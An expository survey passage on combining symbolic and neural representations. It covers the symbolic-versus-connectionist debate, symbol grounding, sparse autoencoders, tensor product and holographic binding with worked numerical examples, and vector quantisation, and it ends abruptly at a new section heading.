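# Learned Representations That Are Both Symbolic and Sub-symbolic: Chunking, Inspection, Editing and Inference

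## Symbols, neural vectors and levels of abstraction

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something else, such as an object, a property or a situation. Researchers have built representations in two main ways. Symbolic systems store knowledge as discrete items, much like words or the letters in algebra, and combine them by explicit rules. Neural networks store knowledge as numbers spread over many simple units and learn those numbers from data. Developers routinely train today's large language models, which are neural networks, on trillions of words and word fragments (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*).

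A person can open a symbolic system, find its rule about squares and change it. A neural vector is learned rather than written by hand, but a person can't find or change such a rule by looking at the vector's several thousand numbers. Some researchers therefore look for representations that would be learned from data and graded in content, but also made of concepts that a person can read, change and reason with one at a time. These concepts would be arranged from specific to abstract. A concept here is a reusable representation of what a set of cases has in common, such as what all squares share.

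### One scene written twice

Suppose a picture shows a red square to the left of a blue circle. A symbolic system might store it as

LeftOf(a, b) ∧ Red(a) ∧ Square(a) ∧ Blue(b) ∧ Circle(b)

where a and b name the objects and ∧ means "and". "Red" and "Square" are symbols: discrete units that keep their identity wherever they occur and that combine with others by rules that ignore their content. The "Red" in this expression is the same "Red" that would appear in an expression about a bus. One such rule might be that LeftOf(x, y) always permits the conclusion RightOf(y, x). Applied to the scene, it yields RightOf(b, a). The rule contains nothing about colours or shapes, and it would work as well for a pair of planets.

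A network with four units might hold the same scene as the list (1.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.7). None of these numbers means "red". The content lies in the whole pattern, and that is what makes the representation sub-symbolic: many units carry it together, and none of them need mean anything alone. The list could have arisen as a sum, with one pattern for each concept in the scene:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
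|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| square | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| blue | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| circle | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| left of | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Mathematicians call such a list a vector. Vectors used in practice are longer. Word2Vec, a widely used set of learned word vectors, represents "airplane" with 300 numbers. A plain sum also loses track of which colour goes with which shape, which the logical expression records. A blue square left of a red circle would produce the same total. Keeping track of these pairings is the problem of binding, and it requires more than addition.

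Vectors represent differences of degree well. If the square is slightly orange, the numbers shift slightly, whereas someone writing a logical expression has to decide whether Red(a) still holds. Vectors can also place similar things near each other. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) describes brain scans in which the pattern for "celery" is closer to the pattern for "tomato" than to the one for "airplane", and reports that such similarities correlate highly with those between Word2Vec's vectors.

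*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 programs built to model the mind as a whole and found the same trade-offs. Symbolic programs excel at planning and reasoning but handle perception and changing environments poorly. Their builders must first write in a large stock of knowledge, but the systems then work immediately. Networks adapt, but they need training before they do anything useful, and later training can damage what they learned earlier. They are also less transparent, and traditional logical inference is hard in them, though not impossible.

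The labels "symbolic" and "sub-symbolic" are applied inconsistently. Developers had labelled only 34 of the 84 programs themselves, and the same ingredient could receive either label. Choosing an action by probability, for example, counts as symbolic in a program called CHREST and as sub-symbolic in one called ACT-R. Kotseruba and Tsotsos classified everything other than explicit symbols and their syntactic manipulation as "sub-symbolic". That is workable for a survey, but it excludes by definition the interesting case, a pattern of numbers that behaves as a symbol. Under the definitions given above, a single state could in principle be both, because "sub-symbolic" describes how a system carries content and "symbol" describes how a unit keeps its identity and combines.

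### The dispute over symbols

The best-known statement of the symbolic view is Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They define a physical symbol system as containing symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are symbols in some physical relation, such as being next to one another; and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression that designates a process if it can carry out that process. Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The means are sufficient in that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence, and necessary in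 that anything generally intelligent will prove on analysis to be a symbol system.

Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that might be false. An intelligent neural network that was not a symbol system would refute the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, so whether a network counts as a counterexample depends on how strictly one defines a symbol. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) relaxes the definition so that each unit of a network is a "hybrid symbol" with a number attached. The success of networks then supports the revised hypothesis, but the hypothesis no longer rules out very much.

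*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) places connectionist models, which use neural networks to model the mind, at a lower level of description than symbolic models. The conceptual level contains the concepts that people consciously use to describe a task. The subconceptual level below it contains subsymbols, which are the activities of individual processing units. A network uses many subsymbols where a symbolic model uses one symbol, and many small numerical operations where a program fetches an item from memory in a single step. Rules can describe the network's behaviour at the conceptual level, but the network doesn't contain those rules. It satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and its behaviour typically departs from the rules in places. Smolensky thought it "far from clear" that such models had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

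The most influential objection came the same year from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). What they call a Classical system has complex representations whose parts are themselves representations. The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged, and the system's processes respond to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two imaginary machines that infer A from "A&B". The Classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The network has a node labelled "A&B" with a connection that excites a node labelled "A". Both machines reach the right answer, but the expression on the tape contains an "A" as a part, while the node labelled "A&B" has no parts. The labels are only for the human reader, and swapping them would not change how the network runs.

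Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity starts with language. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because each entry can be learned separately, but native speakers understand both. The natural explanation is that the two sentences are made of the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the same is true of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations must share parts too. They expected this to hold for animals without language, and were ready to bet that no animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the reverse.

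Fodor and Pylyshyn considered and rejected the solution of giving the network a separate feature for each item in each role, such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient". If "John-agent" is atomic, it is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", so a system's having "John-agent" is no reason to expect it to have "John-patient". They therefore demand an explanation of why the ability to handle one sentence comes with the ability to handle the other, as well as correct behaviour on both.

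Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a Classical system, much as a chip runs a program. In that case, psychology stays symbolic and the network model describes the hardware. It is then an empirical question whether a trained network contains representations with shared parts. According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics replied that some networks are more systematic, and people less systematic, than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that role-and-item structure closely approximates the vectors inside large language models.

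Symbols have their own problem, which Harnad (1990) named in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. His eight conditions for a symbol system require, in brief, that arbitrary physical tokens combine into strings under explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and that the whole system can be interpreted systematically. A thermostat does not qualify because, although it behaves in accordance with a rule about temperature, the rule appears nowhere inside it. Harnad agrees with Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks fail the conditions about composition and systematicity.

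Rules that operate only on a symbol's shape don't explain what the symbol means. Harnad compares this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more meaningless marks. He argues that any meaning a purely symbolic system appears to have is read into it by people. He proposes building symbols from the bottom up. A network learns which features of sensory input reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and the name "horse" is attached to what it has learned. "Stripes" gets its meaning in the same way. The string "zebra = horse & stripes" then inherits its meaning from these names, and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description. Harnad limits the problem to models of the mind, since an automated dictionary can do its job without grounding its symbols in sensory input.

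Silver and Mitchell place the distinction between name and concept inside the system, arguing that a person who reads "peach" has one pattern of neural activity for the written word and another for the fruit. Imaging studies give this some support. Researchers can decode the length of a written word from brain activity about 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appears, while aspects of its meaning emerge gradually between roughly 150 and 450 milliseconds. The eventual pattern is nearly the same for "house" as for the Portuguese "casa". Silver and Mitchell conclude that symbols are tools for communicating, with others and with oneself, and that thinking itself happens in sub-symbolic patterns. The imaging results are consistent with that view but do not establish it, since a thinker of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn describe would also need some neural pattern for each concept.

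### Two kinds of hierarchy

Writers on all sides use "hierarchical" to describe representations with different orderings. An is-a hierarchy runs from general to specific, as in shape, square and red square. A part-whole hierarchy runs from parts to wholes, as in letters, words and sentences. In an is-a hierarchy, squares inherit whatever is true of all shapes. A part need not inherit the properties of its whole, so the side of a square does not have four corners.

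Is-a and part-of orderings are easy to confuse. The series "sport, tennis, tennis serve" is an is-a hierarchy when it classifies texts by subject, because a passage about a tennis serve is also a passage about tennis and about sport. If the series describes the activities themselves, it is no longer an is-a hierarchy, because a serve is part of a tennis match, not a kind of tennis. Harnad's zebra example involves both orderings, because the string "horse & stripes" has "horse" as a part and means that a zebra is a kind of horse.

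Fodor and Pylyshyn, arguing against sub-symbolic theories, draw a related distinction between the features that make up a concept's meaning and the parts of its representation. BACHELOR can be analysed into features such as ADULT, HUMAN and MALE, but this does not show that its representation contains them as parts, as "A&B" contains "A". So evidence that a network orders its concepts from general to specific is not evidence that it can combine them into structured wholes.

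### The machinery of a network

Each unit in a network has an activation, a number it computes from the activations of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight, or strength, of the connection. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the network has learned, while the activations change with every input. A layer is a group of units that work at the same stage and take their input from the stage before. No one specifies what the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, should represent.

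Current language models are transformers, in which each position in a text has its own vector and successive layers add to it. An attention head is a component that calculates how much each position should draw on other positions, and moves information between them accordingly. For example, it might move information about "square" to a later "it". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each position's vector, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that heads read from and write to.

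A feature is a direction or component in a network's activations that is proposed to represent a concept. In the table above, the row for "red" is such a direction. The table represents five concepts with only four units, which is a small example of superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. To measure how much "red" a vector contains, we can multiply it by the "red" row, unit by unit, and add up the results. The "red" row itself scores 1.02, but the "left of" row, which is unrelated to colour, scores 0.65, so this measurement would often detect red where there is none. Large networks have less of this problem because thousands of dimensions leave room for many almost perpendicular directions, and because, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains, only a small fraction of features are active at any time. Even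 so, single units respond in several unrelated contexts, so inspecting them one by one does not reveal the features.

The usual tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer. A sparse one has a middle layer much wider than the layer it studies, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes, and keeps most of it at zero. For an activation vector x it produces

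x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on this input, and m is much larger than the length of x. In the common version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. On the toy scene an ideal result would be five active features and silence from all the others. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a feature will match a human concept, and a person or another model has to label each one afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

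Researchers can test such a label with an intervention, in which they change an internal activation and observe how the output changes. They can delete a feature (ablation), substitute the activation from another input (patching), or push the vector along the feature's direction (steering). If removing the "red" direction stops a network from reporting red squares but not blue ones, the network was using that direction for red. A correlation between the feature and red pictures could not establish this. Editing goes further than intervention, since it is meant to make a lasting change to a stored concept or fact without altering unrelated ones.

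### Four properties

A representation that is both symbolic and sub-symbolic would need four properties. It has learned content if the system learned from data what the representation stands for, which answers Harnad's worry about symbols defined only by other symbols. It has a reusable identity if the same representation recurs wherever the concept does, as when a red bus and a red square share one representation of red. It is readable and editable in isolation if a person can find out what it means, and change it, without understanding or disturbing the rest of the system. It is usable by general rules if a rule can apply to it in any suitable role, as the rule about left and right applies to any two objects.

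A representation can have some of these properties without the others, as Harnad's horse-naming network shows. The network learned what horses look like from examples. Its output has a limited kind of reusable identity, because it gives the same name to a grey horse and a brown one, near or far. A person can read the name but cannot safely edit the weights that produce it, because the weights that pick out horses may also help to pick out donkeys. General rules cannot yet use the name. A network that responds "horse" to horses and "stripes" to stripes has what Harnad calls "an inert taxonomy", and it cannot combine the names to describe a zebra.

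## How a vector can hold a structured expression

A sum of concept vectors records which concepts are present in a scene but not how they are combined. The four-number vectors given earlier for red, square, blue and circle add up to (0.6, 0.3, 1.1, 1.0) whether the scene contains a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle. Longer vectors would not help, because the order and grouping of the terms never affect a sum.

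One remedy is to give every combination its own unit, so that one unit means "red square" and another "blue circle". A hundred colours and a hundred shapes would need ten thousand units, and the unit for red squares would have nothing in common with the unit for red circles. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected the same arrangement when they considered atomic features such as "John-agent".

Another remedy gives each role its own group of units. NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of input units for each position. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) compares such pools to the registers of a digital computer. The pools keep the letters separate, but a network with seven pools cannot hold an eighth letter. The roles are also places in the network rather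 than patterns, so two roles cannot resemble each other the way two fillers can.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", a fills the role of first letter, b the second and a the third. Each pair of role and filler includes its position, so the pairs can be listed in any order. This means they can be added together without losing the order of the letters, even though adding concepts that have no roles attached loses information.

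A single pair is the outer product of the filler's vector and the role's vector, written ⊗. It contains every product of a number from the filler with a number from the role:

(a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd)

The vector for a whole structure is the sum of its pairs, f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …, where each f is a filler and each r is its role. For the coloured shapes, let the fillers be red = (2, 1) and blue = (−1, 3), and the roles be "colour of the square" = (0.6, 0.8) and "colour of the circle" = (0.8, −0.6).

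| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ⊗ square | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| blue ⊗ circle | −0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Sum: red square, blue circle | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum: blue square, red circle | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The two scenes now have different vectors. We can recover the colour of the square from the first scene by multiplying each half of the scene's vector, number by number, by the square's role and adding the products within that half. Units 1 and 2 give 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2, and units 3 and 4 give 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1. The result is (2, 1), the vector for red. The same steps with the circle's role give (−1, 3), the vector for blue.

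This operation is called unbinding. Multiplying the sum by a role vector gives a sum of all the fillers, each weighted by the inner product of its own role with that vector. (The inner product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results.) Here each role has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so only the chosen role's filler remains. The operation is symmetric, so a filler can also be used to find its role. If red fills several roles, the result is a mixture of those roles.

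None of the four units represents "red" or "square" on its own, and every unit contributes to both colours. Yet a rule can operate on the structure without regard to its content. One such rule replaces the two numbers p and q in each half of the vector with 0.96p + 0.28q and 0.28p − 0.96q. Applied to (0.4, 2.2, 3.0, −1.0), it gives (1.0, −2.0, 2.6, 1.8), the vector for a blue square and a red circle. The rule exchanges the two role vectors and leaves the fillers unchanged, so it would also swap green and yellow.

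Smolensky proves similar results for standard operations on symbols. One fixed linear transformation removes the first letter of any string, and another extracts the left branch of any tree. In a linear transformation, each output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, so a single layer of connections can compute it. Registers are a special case of the scheme. If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler appears unchanged in its own units.

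### Overlapping roles and crosstalk

Red could be recovered cleanly because the roles were perpendicular. Suppose the square's role is (1, 0) and the circle's is (0.2, 0.98). Both have length 1, to two decimal places, but their inner product is 0.2. The sum for a red square and a blue circle is then (1.8, −0.98, 1.6, 2.94). Reading the square's role returns (1.8, 1.6), which is red plus 0.2 of blue. Reading the circle's role returns (−0.6, 3.2), which is blue plus 0.2 of red. Engineers call this interference crosstalk. In general, the share of the wrong filler is the cosine of the angle between the roles, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths.

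The vector still contains the exact answer. A different reading vector, (1, −0.204), has an inner product of 1 with the square's role and 0 with the circle's. Applying it to the same four numbers returns (2, 1) again. Smolensky proves that such a vector exists for every role in a structure as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. But n independent roles need at least n role units. The reading vector for one role also depends on all the other roles, so it has to be computed, and recomputed when a role is added.

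Beyond that point the representation degrades gradually. Smolensky calculates that two unit-length roles chosen at random in N dimensions have an expected overlap of about √(2/(π(N−1))) in size, which is 0.08 for 100 role units and 0.04 for 400. He finds that the summed sizes of all the intrusions equal the correct filler at about 13 bindings with 100 role units and about 26 with 400, so quadrupling the units only doubles the number of bindings. He notes that this estimate is very conservative, because the errors have both signs and largely cancel. If they behave like independent random numbers, their total grows with the square root of the number of bindings, and the number of bindings a network can hold at a given level of error rises roughly in proportion to its role units.

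Which roles to use is a separate decision, and a bad choice brings the original problem back. If both objects share the roles "colour" and "shape", the sum for a red square and a blue circle contains both colours and both shapes but doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. In Smolensky's example with strings, storing "ab" and "cd" together by position gives the same total as storing "ad" and "cb". The totals differ if the role of each letter is instead "followed by b" or "followed by d". But roles that depend on neighbours can also fail to distinguish strings. If a letter's role consists of the letters on either side of it, "aaa" and "aaaa" produce the same set of letter-role pairs. A tensor product therefore preserves only the structure that the chosen roles already pick out.

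### Nesting at a fixed width

Tensor products grow with each level of nesting. In "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", Mark is the agent of the eating, and the eating is the object of the causing. Encoding Mark's place in that sentence takes the product of three vectors, one for Mark and one for each of the two roles. If every vector has 512 numbers, Mark's place in "Mark ate the fish" takes 512², or 262,144 numbers, and his place in the longer sentence takes 512³, about 134 million. Shorter role vectors slow this growth but don't stop it. A tree with only two roles, left and right, can use two numbers for each role vector. A 512-number word ten levels down then needs 512 × 2¹⁰ numbers, or 524,288.

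Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, keeps the size fixed by compressing the outer product. His binding operation is circular convolution, written ⊛, which adds up the products along wrapped diagonals of the outer product's grid. For two vectors c and x of three numbers each, the nine products become three sums:

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂, t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂, t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

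The result t is as long as c or x, so it can be bound again, to any depth, without getting longer. Recovering x from t requires only c. The first number, for example, comes from multiplying c and t position by position:

c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ = x₀(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)(c₀c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₂c₀)

Plate draws the numbers in each vector at random, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, where n is the vector's length. The first bracket is then close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so the result is x₀ plus some noise. The noise would swamp x₀ if the vectors had only three numbers, but it becomes manageable with hundreds.

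"Mark ate the fish" becomes a sum of a label and two bindings:

eat + agent ⊛ Mark + object ⊛ the-fish

This sum, scaled to about unit length, can fill the object role in the sentence about hunger. It also keeps some of the graded similarity of ordinary vectors. Plate encoded several sentences in 512 numbers each and measured their inner products. "John saw Mark" and "John saw the fish" scored 0.71, while "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" scored 0.33, although the second pair uses the same words. The similarity therefore depends on who did what, and a system can compare two sentences without first extracting their parts.

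### Clean-up, noise and capacity

The vector extracted from a convolution is only a noisy copy of the original filler. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory, a separate store of every vector the system might need to produce. The memory compares the noisy vector with each stored vector and returns the closest. In his simulation, each person's vector combined features shared by all people with a random part unique to that person, so when the memory returned the wrong vector for a person, it tended to be another person's.

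| Question | Best match | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who ate, in "Mark ate the fish"? | Mark (0.62) | John (0.47) |
| What did Mark eat, in the same sentence? | the fish (0.69) | fish in general (0.44) |
| Who ate, in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish"? | Mark (0.27) | Paul (0.23) |
| What did John eat, in "John ate"? | food (0.07) | the bread (0.06) |

The system correctly answered every question that had an answer, but the margin for the nested sentence is small. A slower method widens it by first extracting the whole embedded sentence, which the clean-up memory matches to "Mark ate the fish" at 0.63 against 0.46 for "John ate", and then reading the agent from the clean copy. This works only if the embedded sentence is already in the clean-up memory, so the system has to store a new sentence there first or accept the noisier reading. In the last row, nothing matches well, which is how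 the system can detect an empty role.

The noise depends on the length of the vectors and on how much they hold. Each additional unrelated pair adds about 1/n to the variance of a match, so with 512 numbers its typical contribution is 0.04. Plate fitted a formula for the length needed to store k pairs drawn from m possible items, with a probability q of making any mistake in identifying them:

n ≈ 4.5(k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

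The length a vector needs grows much faster with the number of pairs it stores than with the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 1,024 items and a one per cent chance of a mistake, a vector needs about 370 numbers to store three pairs and about 660 to store six. Raising the vocabulary to a million while storing three pairs increases the requirement to only about 480. The formula assumes that the vectors are independent and that no item appears in more than one pair. Similar items, such as several people, raise the error rate.

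Nested structures follow nearly the same rule, with k counting every term in the fully expanded sum. The sentence about hunger has five terms. Deeper nesting requires more units in a tensor product, whereas each added term in a holographic representation adds noise. A fixed-width holographic vector can therefore encode a structure of any depth, but its parts can be recovered only if the structure has few enough terms. Plate recommends his vectors for small, cohesive pieces and some other kind of memory for long lists.

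Convolving two vectors gives the same result in either order, so "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" can be confused when a structure contains other structures of the same type. Giving each verb its own agent and object roles mostly avoids this, as does shuffling the numbers in the two vectors differently before combining them. The vectors must also look random, which the output of a camera or microphone generally does not. Plate suggests using another memory to translate between such output and random-looking vectors.

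Researchers now group holographic representations with several related schemes under the name vector-symbolic architectures. Binary spatter codes, for example, use long strings of bits. They bind two strings by writing 1 wherever the strings differ and 0 wherever they agree, and binding the result with either string recovers the other exactly. A majority vote at each position combines several bindings into one string of the same length. The vote discards information, so these codes still need a clean-up memory when they hold several pairs.

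This kind of system comes closest to having ordinary symbols in its clean-up memory. Between clean-ups, a vector may be 62 per cent similar to the vector for Mark and 47 per cent similar to the one for John. Clean-up replaces it with the stored vector for Mark, which is exactly the same every time. This requires a list of permitted items, which someone has to supply or the system has to build.

### Replacing one filler

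Because a structure is a sum, changing one part takes one subtraction and one addition. Turning the red square green means subtracting red ⊗ square and adding green ⊗ square. If green is (0, 2), the vector (0.4, 2.2, 3.0, −1.0) becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 3.6, −0.2). All four numbers change, but only the square's color is different: reading the square's role now returns (0, 2), and reading the circle's role still returns (−1, 3).

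If the roles overlap, with an inner product of 0.2, turning the square green shifts a simple reading of the circle's colour by (−0.4, 0.2), although an exact reading shows no change. The edit itself goes wrong if the subtracted pattern comes from a simple reading of the square's colour, because crosstalk changes red's (2, 1) to (1.8, 1.6). Subtracting this removes the red but also takes 0.2 of blue out of the square's role, so an exact reading of the square's colour then gives (0.2, 1.4) instead of green's (0, 2).

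In a holographic representation, the clean-up memory supplies the pattern to subtract. Plate uses this to build a stack, in which the system can add or remove only the top item. To remove the top item, the system identifies it, subtracts its clean version and moves the rest up by unbinding. Because unbinding is approximate, repeated additions and removals gradually corrupt the items underneath. Vectors whose frequency components all have the same magnitude avoid this, because their approximate inverse is exact. Most other vectors also have an exact inverse, but it usually amplifies any noise in the sum.

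Convolution also allows a single operation to replace a variable wherever it occurs in a structure. Binding the structure to the inverse of x and then to y turns each term of the form x ⊛ a into roughly y ⊛ a. Terms without x turn into noise.

### Possible or necessary?

A tensor product can represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", since the two thoughts have the same fillers in swapped roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why any mind capable of one thought is capable of the other. *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991; first published 1990) put this question to Smolensky as a dilemma. If a network's processes respond to the parts of its representations, the network merely implements a Classical symbol system. If they don't, nothing explains why a mind with one ability also has the other.

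Smolensky wanted the parts to be real but not Classical. Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first is physically present whenever the second is, as "A" is whenever someone writes "A&B". Neither red's (2, 1) nor the pattern for red bound to the square is present in this way in the vector (0.4, 2.2, 3.0, −1.0), and infinitely many other pairs of patterns add up to the same four numbers. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that Smolensky's parts cannot explain what he needs them to explain, because only the activities actually present in the units can cause anything.

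Their other objection is that tensor products don't guarantee systematicity, whereas people and Classical systems must be systematic because of how they work. An engineer could build a tensor product network that is systematic, but could equally well build one that represents John loving the girl and never the girl loving John. Showing that a network can have both thoughts therefore doesn't explain why real minds always can.

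Smolensky replied at length, and McLaughlin (1997) answers only part of that reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. Smolensky holds that higher cognition needs two levels of description. At the lower level there are only units passing activation to one another. Because the network is organised in a special way, the same activity also amounts to a kind of symbolic computation at the higher level. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses this division to argue that connectionists can explain systematic representation without implementing a Classical architecture.

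The colour-swapping calculation supports Smolensky on the question of parts. No step picks out red, yet the result is right for every pair of colours. This would look like a coincidence if we described only the four activities. The calculation works because the vector is a sum of fillers bound to roles, and it acts only on the roles. Parts can therefore explain what a network does even if they are not present individually, although this does not make them causes in the sense that Fodor and McLaughlin wanted.

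The demand for necessity is harder to meet, but it is hard for Classical systems too. A programmer can write a Classical grammar in which "John" may appear only as a subject. Its sentences have shared parts, but it cannot generate "the girl loves John". To prevent this, the programmer must add a rule that any noun can appear wherever another noun can. A network's designer can likewise require every filler to combine with every role. In both cases the guarantee comes from the added requirement, not the format. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that the requirement is natural in a symbol system and arbitrary in a network. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one about natural law.

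Other critics denied that thought is systematic. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defends the challenge from these critics by spelling out what systematicity means, and leaves aside attempts to meet the challenge.

No designer chooses the roles in a trained network, so the dispute becomes partly a matter of measurement. An investigator can propose a set of roles, fit one vector to each filler and each role, and check how closely sums of their products reproduce the network's activations. The check must include combinations left out of the fitting, because an investigator could otherwise give every sentence its own role and fit any activations at all. A stricter test is to replace the network's activation with the fitted sum and check whether the output stays the same.

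McCoy and colleagues reported a close fit for large language models, which suggests that training can produce this form without anyone building it in. If so, the parts are more than a theorist's notation. Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that training only happened to produce a systematic network and could have produced an unsystematic one. This objection is weaker if networks with different designs and training data keep developing the same form, because that regularity would itself need a law-like explanation.

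## The chunking problem: from raw data to reusable concepts

Binding requires units to combine. In the examples so far, someone had already chosen red, blue, square and circle as the units, and Plate's clean-up memory needs a list of permitted items before it can turn a noisy vector into a symbol. A camera supplies only brightness values and a microphone only changes in air pressure, so a system that learns from such data has to find its own units.

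The difficulty is circular. A system can't notice that a pattern recurs until it describes its input in units that can recur, and it can't know which units are worth having until it knows which patterns recur. Take the string "thedogsawthecat". Someone who knows the words can see that an article comes before each noun, and someone who knows that pattern has a reason to prefer "the dog saw" to "the dogs aw". A learner who knows neither has 16,384 ways to divide the 15 letters. The methods below all start by fixing something, such as an alphabet, the number of units or their average length, and then adjust the rest to fit the data.

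The word "chunk" entered psychology with George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller observed that people can repeat back roughly seven items, whether the items are digits or whole words, so the limit is on the number of chunks, not the amount of information in them. One volunteer who learned to recode binary digits in groups could repeat about 40 of them. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a position for five seconds. A master put about 16 pieces back correctly and a beginner about four, but the master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed randomly, so it came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces. CHREST, one of the cognitive architectures mentioned earlier, turned this theory into a program. It sorts each pattern through a branching network of tests until it reaches a stored chunk. If the pattern matches the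 chunk, CHREST adds detail to the chunk, and if not, it adds a new branch to the network. Its chess version starts with the pieces and squares already identified, so it doesn't address how to learn them from raw data.

### Turning continuous signals into discrete units

Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a list called a codebook. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu placed a codebook between the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder. The encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, the nearest codebook entry replaces that vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these entries alone.

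Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the encoder turns a patch of brick wall into (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances to the three entries are 0.13, 1.13 and 4.93, so the decoder receives (1, 0). Another patch of brick gives (0.9, −0.1), which is also nearest to (1, 0), so the decoder receives the same vector. Encoding every patch this way turns the image into a grid of code numbers, and each number stands for the same vector wherever it occurs. Plate's clean-up memory also replaces a vector with the nearest one on a list, but here the list is built by training.

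Training has to adjust the encoder, the decoder and the codebook together, but choosing the nearest entry makes the encoder hard to train. A small change to the encoder's output usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the reconstruction error doesn't show how to improve the encoder. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which calculates the correction that the decoder's input needs and applies it to the encoder's output, as if the output had not been replaced by an entry. Another term in the training objective moves each entry towards the vectors assigned to it. The two brick patches average (0.85, 0.1), so moving their entry a tenth of the way towards that average gives (0.985, 0.01). A further term keeps the encoder's outputs near their entries.

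The best codebook entries and the best encoder depend on each other, so training adjusts both in small steps. This can converge to a poor solution. An entry that starts far from every vector is never the nearest to any of them, so it never moves, and a large codebook may end up with most of its entries unused.

The 2017 system represented each 128 by 128 pixel image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, drawn from a list of 512. When it was trained on speech without transcripts, the researchers could identify the phoneme, or speech sound, from its codes about half the time. Always guessing the most common phoneme would have been right 7 per cent of the time. So some codes corresponded to units that linguists recognise. The borders between codes are still arbitrary. For example, the outputs (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) are almost identical but receive different codes.

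An object usually covers many patches, so a code for one patch rarely describes a whole object. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), Locatello and colleagues give a network a fixed number of vectors, called slots, that compete for parts of the image. The network divides a total weight of 1 at each location among the slots, according to how well they match it. It then updates each slot from a weighted average of the locations. After a few rounds, the slots tend to represent separate objects. A single slot then holds both the redness and the squareness of an object, which helps with binding. But its content is an ordinary vector with no fixed identity, and someone has to choose the number of slots. The clearest results came from computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes.

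### Learning where to cut

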